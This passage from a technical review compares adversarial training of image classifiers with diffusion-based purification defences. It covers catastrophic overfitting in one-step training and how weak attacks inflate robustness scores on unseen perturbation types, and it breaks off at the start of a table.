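Adversarial training gained 43 to 47 points against the one-step attack, but at most 6 points when the attacker took several smaller steps towards the same class. When the attacker took several steps away from the true class instead, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The norm, type and range of sizes were the same for all the attacks, so nearly all of the apparent gain depended on the attack algorithm.

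The scores under the one-step attack also rise slightly between ε = 2 and ε = 8. True robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows, so even without the multi-step tests, this increase is a warning that the one-step attack overestimates robustness.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The deeper problem is that one-step training has an easy way to succeed without making the network robust. With FGSM in place of the inner maximum, training minimises

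$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

The weights $\theta$ appear in both the network under attack and the gradient that guides the attack. Training can lower this loss by making the network resist harmful changes, or by making the loss so curved around each image that the gradient there no longer points to a harmful change. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) identifies the second outcome as a "degenerate global minimum" of one-step training, in which a linear approximation of the loss becomes unreliable.

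Training can reach this outcome suddenly. A partly robust network can lose all its accuracy under PGD within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training images), which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8 levels and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

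| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8 levels | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 levels | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 levels | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

Clean accuracy can't be used to detect this failure, since the two networks with no robustness have some of the highest clean accuracies. People use FGSM anyway because it is fast, taking about 12 minutes in this experiment compared with 69 for PGD.

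*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks one such collapse on the test images. Before the collapse, FGSM was a decent substitute for PGD, since the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have thought that the network's robustness had doubled.

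To see what changed, they compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a random change within the ℓ∞ limit. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the allowed set, so that a single step finds the worst change. It is near 0 if gradients at nearby points are almost unrelated. The measure dropped sharply at the moment of collapse. FGSM had begun to follow a direction that was valid only very close to the original image, whereas PGD recomputes the direction at each step. Even a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters could fail like this.

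### Why a random start helps, and when it stops helping

More varied training examples are evidently not the main reason a random start works, though Wong and colleagues thought they were. FGSM from the original image changes practically every value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD training with every change pushed out to +ε or −ε before use, which removed the same variety. That network scored 50.64% under attack, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

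Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average change shorter, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. For a random start followed by a step of size $\alpha$, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With ε at 8 levels and a step of 10, this comes to about 7.1 levels. With a step of 16, it is exactly 8, as in FGSM without a random start, because a step that large always reaches the limit. That fits Wong and colleagues' table, where a step of 10 worked and a step of 16 failed completely.

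If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do about as well as the random-start method, and it did. With early stopping, FGSM training with a step of 7 levels and no randomness reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random-start method and 36.35% for FGSM with the full 8 levels.

A random start only moves the point at which FGSM training fails. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it raised the largest perturbation at which training worked from 6 to 9 levels, but accuracy was 0% at 10. Longer training can also cause failure. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 without preventing it.

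Researchers have proposed several more lasting remedies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a term to the training loss, GradAlign, that keeps nearby gradients aligned. Their FGSM networks avoided the collapse at larger limits and came close to PGD training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead switches to PGD for a few batches whenever overfitting sets in. The networks repeatedly overfitted and recovered even without a random start, and the paper concludes that the ability to recover is what matters. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization* starts the single step from an already adversarial change. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) penalizes rapid changes in the network's output and averages the weights over training. It also finds that small steps avoid the collapse.

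These explanations don't agree completely, but all the remedies either keep the single step accurate or bring in a better search when it fails.

### Models trained with several steps

Training on PGD makes this shortcut much harder to find, because a gradient that is misleading only at the original image doesn't stop the attack. A stronger algorithm within the same limit then lowers the score modestly. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 3 points lower under AutoAttack than in its published result, and in Lee and Kim's comparison, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the scores of six ℓ∞-trained networks by 2.6 to 3.9 points.

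The networks tested under ℓ2 lost more, 5.8 to 7.7 points, so the choice of test algorithm still matters after training on a multi-step attack. But these losses are much smaller than a fall from 86.7% to zero.

Training on a weak algorithm does not always produce false robustness either. Wong and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, one with PGD and one with random-start FGSM, and used an exact method to check whether any allowed change could fool them. At ε = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the FGSM-trained network had a proven robust accuracy of 96.8% and the PGD-trained one 96.7%. The FGSM-trained network scored 97.53% under PGD, less than a point above its proven value. Exact checks are impractical for the larger CIFAR-10 networks, but this result shows that an attack too weak for testing can still be good enough for training.

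Training on an attack algorithm isn't by itself evidence that a model's score is too high. An evaluator has to run a better attack to find out.

### Changes larger than the trained limit

For each image, let $r_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network fail. True robust accuracy at a limit $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $r_i > \varepsilon$. This share falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, but nothing in the definition makes it drop sharply at the value used in training. A sharp drop is still plausible, because training at 8 levels penalises failures at 8 levels or less and only indirectly encourages robustness at 9.

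The early evidence on this question is hard to interpret. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at a fixed ε became robust "only to that specific value", so they drew a different limit, of up to 16 levels, for each training image. But a network that withstands every change of up to 8 levels must also withstand every change of up to 4. If their remark includes smaller values, as the wording suggests, the networks weren't robust even at the trained value. They had probably learned to recognise changes of one particular strength, which would be another form of the same algorithm problem.

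Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training on slightly smaller changes than the attacker uses doesn't always reduce robustness. Their FGSM networks trained on changes of 7 levels scored 45.35% against an attacker allowed 8, nine points more than networks trained on 8. They also found that, contrary to earlier reports, FGSM training with small changes could give some robustness at much larger limits, although PGD training at those limits did better.

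When the attack is larger than those used in training, part of any loss in accuracy comes from its greater strength. Ten-step PGD training gave a small residual network 50.48% accuracy at 8 levels. A network trained and tested at 16 levels scored 30.65%, so doubling the limit lowered accuracy by about 20 points even though training had covered the new size. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks scored 43.43% at 2 levels and 30.18% at 4, again with matching sizes in training and testing.

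A network trained for 8 levels and attacked at 16 should be compared with a network trained for 16. It would probably score below the second network's 30.65%, and only that shortfall would be due to the unseen size. The rest of its drop from 50% would be due to the attacker's extra strength, not a failure to generalise.

### What a purifier's settings have seen

DiffPure's diffusion model trains only on clean images, but its designers still have to choose the noise level $t^*$. Nie and colleagues varied it for three attacks and found a different best value for each. In the text, they give 0.075 for ℓ∞ changes, 0.1 for ℓ2 changes and 0.15 for spatial distortion. The first two values seem to be swapped, since the main results use 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.075 for ℓ2, and they explain in the next sentence that the ℓ2 attack disturbs images the least and so needs the least noise.

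Under the noise schedule that Lee and Kim give, with pixel values running from −1 to 1, the standard deviation of the added noise nearly doubles, from about 0.25 at $t^* = 0.075$ to 0.32 at 0.1 and 0.46 at 0.15. Nie and colleagues also used $t^* = 0.15$ on ImageNet, and 0.4 and 0.5 on celebrity portraits, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels.

Nie and colleagues used information about the attack to choose $t^*$, and they seem to have used the test images too, since they mention no separate sample for this choice.

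Still, one number can't fit an attack as closely as the millions of weights in a trained network. Under BPDA with ℓ∞ changes, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 increased DiffPure's accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40%, which suggests that tuning $t^*$ can raise accuracy by roughly four points, at least under a weak attack. In DiffPure's comparison on unseen threats, the adversarially trained networks scored on average 38 points higher on the type of change they had trained on than on the others. DiffPure used $t^* = 0.125$ for all three attacks in that comparison, so it gained nothing there from separate tuning.

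A purifier's best noise level also depends on the attack algorithm. Lee and Kim varied the noise level $t^*$ of a purifier with five denoising steps, using PGD with 20 averaged gradients as the attack. Accuracy rose until $t^*$ reached 0.2, twice DiffPure's value for ℓ∞ changes. Between 0.1 and 0.2, it rose from 44.77% to 50.43% with random denoising steps and from 37.15% to 51.29% with deterministic ones. Nie and colleagues had tuned DiffPure against a weaker attack, and a setting that looks best under a weak attack can be far from the best under a stronger one.

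Lee and Kim say that proper validation of such settings is "impossible in general", because diffusion models train without adversarial examples. In one sense, a designer could easily validate them by setting aside some training images, attacking them and choosing the noise level that works best. But the designer would have to pick an attack first, and the purifier would then be fitted, if only loosely, to that attack.

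They searched widely for settings that maximised their own purifier's robust accuracy and found that it helped to use little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones. The eight rounds follow the same pattern on each dataset, but the noise level in the last two is 0.125 on CIFAR-10, 0.2 on ImageNet and 0.08 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10, they apparently kept the same settings for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, since the clean accuracy is identical for both. That makes the ℓ2 score a better test of generalisation than it would be if they had tuned separately for each attack.

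### Purifiers trained on attacks

Some designers train the purifier itself on adversarial examples. Lin and colleagues cite two attempts from 2019 that learned mainly to undo particular kinds of change and so did poorly on others. Their own method, AToP, is meant to avoid this by damaging the image at random before the purifier repairs it. ADBM, which Li and colleagues published the same year as AToP, is also trained on adversarial noise.

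AToP starts with an ordinary classifier and a generative model that can fill in missing parts of an image. Its simplest version blanks out random patches covering a quarter of the image. A second version adds Gaussian noise before blanking out the patches. A third makes four noisy copies with different patches missing, and assembles the final image only from the parts the model has filled in.

For training, Lin and colleagues make FGSM examples, pass them through this process and update the purifier while leaving the classifier unchanged. The loss is

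$$L_{\mathrm{purifier}} = L_{\mathrm{original}} + \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{classifier}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

$L_{\mathrm{original}}$ rewards realistic pictures that stay close to the input. $L_{\mathrm{classifier}}$ is the classifier's loss on the purified picture, computed with the correct label. The purifier therefore doesn't have to erase the attacker's change, as long as the classifier gives the right answer. Unlike DiffPure, the purifier learns directly from attacks and labels.

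On CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ limit, this training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.57% to 72.85%. Accuracy rose even more with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, from 63.69% to 80.47%, although FGSM examples don't represent ℓ2 attacks. In DiffPure's three-attack comparison, AToP scored 71.2% under ℓ∞ changes, 73.4% under ℓ2 changes and 56.4% under spatial distortion. These scores are 1.2 to 2.5 points above DiffPure's published ones, which is too small a difference to rank the two methods on samples of 512 images. Still, the scores show no sign that AToP specialised in the norm it trained on.

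A further experiment shows more clearly what the purifier learned. Lin and colleagues attacked a smaller CIFAR-10 system under ℓ∞ changes, using BPDA.

| Damage before repair | Trained on FGSM examples | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patches | No | 16.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Yes | 91.99 | 36.72 | 39.45 |
| Noise and missing patches | No | 55.08 | 70.90 | 67.97 |
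| | Yes | 89.84 | 84.57 | 84.38 |
| Four noisy copies | No | 67.97 | 70.70 | 70.31 |
| | Yes | 70.90 | 72.07 | 73.44 |

With missing patches alone, the trained purifier scored 55 points higher under FGSM than under 20-step PGD. The purifier received most of the FGSM pattern intact and seems to have learned it, much as Kurakin and colleagues' classifier did. Adding noise reduced the gap to about 5 points, which supports Lin and colleagues' claim that random damage prevents the purifier from learning the training attack too closely. In a similar test on ten ImageNet classes, however, the version with missing patches scored lower under FGSM (40.62%) than under PGD (45.12%).

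In the same table, the version with noise scored 55.08% under one-step FGSM and 70.90% under PGD before training, although PGD should search the same set of perturbations better. PGD was evidently failing, so the improvement from 70.90% to 84.57% after training isn't reliable evidence of greater robustness.

Lin and colleagues also ran PGD with averaged gradients under an ℓ2 limit of 1, as Lee and Kim advise. Training on FGSM examples raised accuracy against 20 steps of this attack from 15.04% to 22.46% with missing patches, from 63.09% to 68.75% with added noise, and from 26.17% to 41.60% with four noisy copies. This is better evidence that the benefit carries over to another norm. But 20 steps is few for a randomised defence, and Lee and Kim used 200. The best-scoring version of the purifier needs only one pass through its network, so a longer test with full gradients should be feasible.

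### Removing each kind of inflation

A purifier with one adjusted noise level has seen less of the attack than AToP, and AToP has seen less than a classifier whose every weight depends on adversarial examples. How much this inflates a score depends on what the attacker can really do. Let $\Delta'$ be the full set of changes available to the attacker, including everything in the tested set $\Delta$. For a fixed defence, write $R(\Delta)$ for its true robust accuracy on a set and $R_A(\Delta)$ for its score under attack algorithm $A$. Then

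$$R_A(\Delta)-R(\Delta') = \big[R_A(\Delta)-R(\Delta)\big] + \big[R(\Delta)-R(\Delta')\big]$$

Neither bracket can be negative. A stronger algorithm reduces the first, but only a test with other changes can reveal the second.

For Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed network, the first bracket was 86.7 points, and one run of PGD revealed all of it. For the ℓ∞-trained network in DiffPure's comparison, the second bracket was probably close to 44 points, because the network scored 49.0% under ℓ∞ changes but 4.8% under spatial distortion. The roughly 27 points DiffPure lost when attacked with full gradients under ℓ∞ changes belong to the first bracket.

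## Which defence holds up against changes it was not built for

In DiffPure's original comparison, the purifier scored about 50 points higher than an ℓ∞-trained network on both ℓ2 changes and spatial distortion. All those scores came from attacks that used the same weak gradients, and a full-gradient attack under the ℓ∞ limit later lowered its score by about 27 points. DiffPure would still be well ahead after a similar drop on unseen changes, but we can't assume the drop would be similar without repeating those tests with a full-gradient attack.

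Li and colleagues did this for two norms when they tested their purifier, ADBM. Their comparison is unusually well matched because ADBM and the adversarially trained networks were all trained only on ℓ∞ changes.

### How ADBM is trained

DiffPure's diffusion model was trained only on clean pictures, but under attack it receives noisy pictures that still contain most of the attacker's change. Li and colleagues therefore train the same model further on pictures that contain such changes.

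Let $x$ be a clean image, $\delta$ the attacker's change, $z$ Gaussian noise and $t^*$ the noise level at which purification starts. The training input at time $t$ can be written as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\big(z + m_t\,\delta\big), \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha(t^*)}{1-\alpha(t^*)}\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)}}$$

and the network $n_\phi$ learns to predict everything inside the bracket:

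$$\mathbb{E}_{z,t}\,\big\| z + m_t\,\delta - n_\phi(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

With $\delta = 0$ this is ordinary diffusion training. At $t = t^*$ the input is exactly the noisy attacked image that DiffPure would start from, and the attack's contribution to the input shrinks to zero as $t$ approaches 0. A network that predicted the bracketed term perfectly would remove the noise and the attack together.

Li and colleagues prove that if this loss is small, a single denoising step brings the image close to the clean original on average. Their guarantee is stronger than Nie and colleagues' bound for DiffPure, which is never smaller than the attacker's change. But it holds only if the loss is small for the type of change the attacker makes, and a small loss on ℓ∞ changes does not guarantee a small loss on ℓ1 changes.

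To find $\delta$, they run three PGD steps within the usual ℓ∞ limit to raise a fixed classifier's loss on the denoised image. They draw a new time and noise for each training step but hold both constant while PGD runs, so the attack needs no averaging. Dropping the classifier from the attack, or letting the time or noise vary during PGD, lowers average robust accuracy over three norms from 53.5% to about 50%, slightly above DiffPure's 49.1%.

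The extra training takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of what the original diffusion model needed, and leaves the classifier unchanged. ADBM also works with classifiers it wasn't trained with. When trained against a WideResNet-70-16 and then placed in front of a WideResNet-28-10, it averaged 52.9%, compared with 53.1% for a version trained directly on the smaller network. With a vision transformer, the transferred version averaged 43.2% and the directly trained version 45.1%.

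### ADBM against adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues limited perturbations to 8/255 in ℓ∞, 12 in ℓ1 and 1 in ℓ2. They attacked the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack and the purifiers with full-gradient PGD, using 200 steps with 20 runs each. They repeated the experiment on SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels) and ImageNet-100 (a hundred ImageNet classes at full resolution). The table shows the adversarially trained network with the highest ℓ∞ score in each case.

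| Images | Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ (seen) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| | DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| | ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 95.56 | 64.00 | 0.14 | 5.07 |
| | DiffPure | 93.9 | 39.7 | 46.1 | 63.3 |
| | ADBM | 93.5 | 47.9 | 51.2 | 65.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial training | 57.59 | 38.41 | 10.73 | 27.21 |
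| | ADBM | 59.6 | 29.3 | 46.0 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | Adversarial training | 79.5 | 50.3 | 3.9 | 23.8 |
| | DiffPure | 77.3 | 22.2 | 55.5 | 58.4 |
| | ADBM | 79.5 | 25.2 | 58.6 | 61.3 |

("Seen" applies to the trained networks and ADBM, not to DiffPure. The ℓ∞ limit is 4/255 on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-100. ImageNet-100 also has larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, of 75 and 2.)

On all four sets of images, the adversarially trained network does better than ADBM under ℓ∞, by 9 to 25 points. ADBM does better under the other two norms, by 35 to 55 points for ℓ1 and 11 to 61 for ℓ2. So the purifier's advantage on unseen norms holds under a full-gradient attack, at least compared with networks trained only for ℓ∞.

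How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can choose the norm. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who can do so reduces the adversarially trained network's accuracy to at most 8.48% and ADBM's to at most 47.7%. If the norm is instead random, with ℓ1 and ℓ2 equally common, the trained network has higher average accuracy than ADBM only when more than about 62% of attacks are ℓ∞.

Most of the advantage comes from purification itself, since DiffPure has it too without training on any attack. ADBM scores 2.5 to 5.5 points higher than DiffPure on CIFAR-10, where each score has a standard deviation of about two points. When Li and colleagues raised DiffPure's noise level $t^*$ from 0.10 to 0.13, its ℓ∞ accuracy rose to 47.85%, level with ADBM's, but its clean accuracy fell to 89.84%. On this evidence, ADBM's special training keeps clean accuracy about two points higher at the same ℓ∞ accuracy.

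### Are the purifiers' ℓ2 scores still too high?

The ℓ2 attacks may have been too weak because their steps were small. Li and colleagues give the PGD step size for these attacks as 0.005. If each step moves that distance, 200 steps cover at most 1.0, which is exactly the limit on CIFAR-10. An attack with a noisy gradient doesn't move in a straight line, so most attempts would end well inside the allowed region. On ImageNet-100, where the limit is 2, the same settings would cover at most half the distance. The ℓ∞ attack doesn't have this problem, because its steps could cross the allowed range many times over.

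The paper's other results fit this suspicion. With full gradients against DiffPure, PGD left accuracy about 20 points lower than AutoAttack did under ℓ∞ and 10 points lower under ℓ1, but only 3 points lower under ℓ2. PGD may not have been able to change the images enough under ℓ2. Even so, ADBM's true ℓ2 accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have to be 34 points below its measured score to match that of the adversarially trained network.

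Du and colleagues provide a partial check, also using full gradients under ℓ2, on 510 CIFAR-10 images, but with a perturbation limit of 0.5. For each attacked image, they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications. DiffPure, which uses a continuous diffusion model, scored 77.65%, a purifier with a discrete diffusion model scored 68.23%, and the smooth energy-based purifier scored 41.76%. Under BPDA, a weaker attack, the same three scored 89.80%, 85.10% and 73.13%, which is 12 to 31 points higher, so weak attacks inflate scores on unseen norms as well.

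Du and colleagues didn't test any adversarially trained network. The nearest comparison is with Lee and Kim's figures at the same limit, where the best WideResNet-28-10 trained for ℓ2 changes scored 78.80% under AutoAttack. DiffPure, with the same classifier design and no training on attacks, scores within about a point of that network. The 50 runs help considerably, as DiffPure scored 70.00% with a single purification.

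The two studies used different ℓ2 limits, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate. A limit of 1 allows twice the change that 0.5 does. The ℓ∞-trained network that scored 28.98% at the larger limit would do no worse at the smaller one, and probably much better, so the purifier's lead of about 30 points may be specific to a fairly large ℓ2 limit.

### Pictures the purifier has not seen

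A purifier's generative model pulls inputs towards pictures like those it was trained on, so the purifier can be poorly suited to other kinds of pictures, whatever the attack. Du and colleagues tested how much this matters by protecting a CIFAR-10 classifier with discrete diffusion models trained on other images.

With a model trained on photographs of food, accuracy under full-gradient ℓ∞ attacks was 7.65%, averaging over 50 runs. With a model trained on CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 with pictures from ImageNet, it was 37.89%, slightly above the 35.48% for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell much less, to 82.75% with the food model, so a user who checked only clean accuracy could easily miss the loss of robustness.

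The claim that purification requires no assumptions therefore holds only for assumptions about the attack. The purifier's training images must still resemble the ones it will clean. Adversarial training also needs suitable images, but a mismatch would show up in ordinary accuracy because the same network does the classifying.

### Low-frequency attacks

The strongest evidence against purifiers on unseen changes comes from an attack designed for them. *DiffBreak: Is Diffusion-Based Purification Robust?* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) presents the attack and also argues for scoring purifiers by majority vote. The attack makes low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the picture, like a soft shadow or a gradual shift of colour. It has no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit. Instead, it keeps the picture looking similar using a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal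 values of a neural network.

Changes that vary gradually across an image are a likely weak point for a method that hides attacks under random noise. At DiffPure's usual setting, the noise on each pixel value (0.32) is much larger than independent changes of 8 levels (0.06). But if an attacker brightens a whole patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 picture, by 8 levels, averaging over the 256 pixels shrinks the noise to 0.02 and leaves the brightening at 0.06. The brighter patch is therefore still detectable, and since real photographs contain such patches, the denoiser is unlikely to remove it.

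*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps and 20 runs per step. DiffPure with a newer diffusion model had 0.0% accuracy, and so did a purifier that denoises in one step. Each trial used only 64 images, but when none of the 64 is classified correctly under attack, accuracy on the full test set is very probably below 5%.

This result disproves the claim that diffusion purifiers resist any attack they haven't seen. It doesn't show that adversarial training would have done better, because the table contains only purifiers. The attack also has no pixel limit, so the 0.0% can't be compared with scores at 8/255. Any classifier fails against an attack with enough freedom, so only a comparison under equal conditions can show which defence fails sooner.

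### TARO's own score

Wesego and Rooshenas report that their own purifier survives the same attack. TARO treats the image as something to optimise. At each step it adds two amounts of noise to the current image and denoises both versions. The lightly noised version gives an estimate $u_f$ that keeps fine detail but perhaps some of the attack as well, and the heavily noised one gives a smoother estimate $u_c$. TARO then moves the image towards

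$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

When $\gamma$ is above 1, the target lies beyond the detailed estimate, further from the smooth one. A $\gamma$ of 1.5 gave the highest ℓ∞ accuracy.

Under the low-frequency attack, TARO scored 90.10% and AAOpt, an earlier purifier from the same team, scored 85.41%. The TARO version in this test includes AAOpt's extra network, which the team had trained on adversarial changes, so it doesn't count as a purifier trained without attacks. The sample was again 64 images, which gives a standard error of almost four points for one trial.

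Both figures come from the designers, and other results in the paper give reason for caution. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit, the version without the extra network scored 88.27%, about 15 points above RobustBench's leader, but the attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full optimisation, the score was 71.09% on 128 images. The version with the extra network scored 86.91% under the first attack and 87.50% under the second.

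AutoAttack is a poor test here, as it is for DiffPure. One of the paper's baselines, Score-Opt, shows how large the error may be. It also optimises the image under a diffusion model, and it scored 74.22% under AutoAttack run through the full optimisation. Li and colleagues tested what appears to be the same method with their full-gradient PGD and a larger classifier, and measured 13.28%. Any differences in settings are unlikely to explain a 61-point gap. A similar attack on TARO by another team would be more informative than further tests by its designers.

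Without its extra network, TARO scored 69.21% under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, lower than its score under ℓ∞. Every other purifier that the paper tests both ways scored higher under ℓ2, DiffPure by 31 points. TARO may really be weaker under ℓ2, or the ℓ∞ attack may have missed many adversarial examples. Adding a term that penalises disagreement between the two denoised estimates raised TARO's ℓ2 score to 88.99%.

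A purifier of this kind updates the image by $x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\nabla G(x_k)$, where $G$ is the quantity it minimises. The attacker's gradient must include the second derivative of $G$, but common software omits this term by default, which accidentally turns the attack into BPDA. Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in the evaluation of the purifier CLIPure. Its two versions had scored 91.1% and 88.0%, but both scored 0.0% once the missing term was restored.

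### Frequency attacks that ignore the purifier

Amerehi and Healy (2025) judge purification far more favourably in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*. Their attack uses a Fourier transform to split an ImageNet picture into frequencies and changes each frequency's strength, its phase (where its light and dark bands fall), the pixel values, or some combination of these. A purifier built like DiffPure, with $t^* = 0.15$, then cleans the result.

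| Classifier | Ordinary network, no defence | Ordinary network with purifier | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.52 | 65.58 | 39.53 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.90 | 74.74 | 64.29 |
| Swin-B | 0.01 | 77.34 | |

(Mean accuracies in per cent over five versions of the attack. The trained networks come from a separate comparison on 512 images.)

The purifier beats adversarial training by 26 points with one network and 10 with another. But the loss that guides the attack is

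$$\lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2 + \log f_y(x')$$

where $x'$ is the altered picture and $f_y(x')$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The attacker minimises this, trading a small change against a low probability. The purifier appears nowhere in it. The attacker therefore computes the change for a classifier without a purifier, while the adversarially trained network faces an attack aimed at the whole of its defence.

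ViT-B-16 correctly classified 74.74% of purified attacked pictures and 75.96% of purified clean ones, so the attack lowered the purified system's accuracy by about one point. The attack had no way to target that system. The low-frequency attack in *DiffBreak* also works on frequencies, but it targets the purifier, and it reduced the accuracy of similar purifiers to zero. The difference in target probably explains more of the gap than any difference in the changes themselves, though the two tests also used different images and constraints.

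The result still suggests that purification protects well against frequency attacks from people who don't know about the purifier. Li and colleagues found the same with four other attacks on ImageNet-100, again with an attacker who didn't know about the purifier. Two of these attacks alter the picture in patches, and two use diffusion models to make natural-looking changes. ADBM kept between 33.9% and 72.4% accuracy and beat both adversarially trained networks on all four.

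Natural damage to pictures tests a defence without relying on gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas tested the purifier TARO on CIFAR-10 pictures with five kinds of corruption, including snow and compression. Average accuracy was 89.1% with TARO, compared with 76.3% for the undefended classifier. Most of the gain came from pictures with Gaussian noise, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 92.0%. On brightened pictures, TARO lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

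### Adversarial training with a broader aim

ADBM's comparison uses networks trained with the narrowest form of adversarial training, which a designer worried about ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks would not have chosen.

Tramèr and Boneh studied the obvious alternative in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Given several sets of allowed changes $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m$, one can train on the worst change from any of them:

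$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{i}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

or on the average of the worst change from each. They proved that in a simple statistical model, robustness to one kind of change must come at the expense of another. In their experiments, networks trained on several kinds didn't match the specialists.

Maini, Wong and Kolter narrowed that gap in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2020). They trained against a single attack that, at every iteration, tries a step suited to each norm and keeps whichever raises the loss most, instead of running one complete attack per norm and keeping the best. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, their network classified 47.0% of images correctly when the attacker could use any of the three norms. Earlier methods had reached 40.6%.

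That is close to ADBM's result. Li and colleagues don't report a score for an attacker who picks the best norm for each image, but it can't exceed 47.7%, ADBM's lowest score against a single norm. The ℓ1 limits are equal and the ℓ∞ limits nearly so, while ADBM faced the larger ℓ2 limit. Both figures are upper bounds from the designers' own attacks, so the result is a rough tie. When the list of norms is known in advance, purification has no clear lead over a network trained on the whole list.

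The list may be incomplete. Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training does without one, by limiting an LPIPS-style distance:

$$\max_{x'} L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varphi(x)$ collects the normalised internal values of a network that looks at $x$. In principle, the allowed set takes in small changes of every type that a person would barely notice. They tested the trained networks on five types of attack, including recolouring and spatial distortion, without training on any of them. Against an attacker free to use any of the five, accuracy was more than double that of the next best method.

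DiffPure's lowest published score was about 25 points above this network's, but full-gradient attacks have since lowered DiffPure's ℓ∞ score to the low or mid forties with larger classifiers, so the gap is much smaller than it looked. Perceptual training also happens to prepare a network for the kind of distance that guides *DiffBreak*'s attack, so running that attack on a perceptually trained network would be informative.

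Amerehi and Healy mention other ways to extend adversarial training beyond its training set. Variation regularisation penalises a network when its internal features vary a lot across the allowed changes. Confidence-calibrated training lowers the network's confidence as changes grow, so that it can extrapolate to larger ones. Dual manifold training uses attacks on both the picture and the hidden variables of a generative model of pictures.

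### Benchmarks with many kinds of change

A defence tested on only two or three chosen attacks may do well by luck, and two benchmarks try to reduce that risk. One is ImageNet-UA, which Kaufmann and colleagues built for *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. It has eighteen attacks outside the usual pixel norms, such as simulated snow whose flakes the attacker positions to do the most harm. Designers of defences aren't supposed to train on these attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a variety of techniques improve robustness to them.

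MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues (2023), measures how robustness changes with both the type and the strength of an attack. Its 180 attacks cover nine types, including pixel norms, spatial changes and colour changes, at twenty strengths each. They tested 16 defended models and found that average robustness had improved over the years, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing. The worst-case measure is harsh, since one attack at its strongest setting can decide the result, but it shows that broad training had not produced a network that withstood every attack.

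These benchmarks would be good for comparing the two defences if every attack could use gradients computed through the purifier. Most evaluations of purifiers on unusual changes have not met that condition, as the next table shows.

| Unseen change | Tested by | How the attack treated the purifier |
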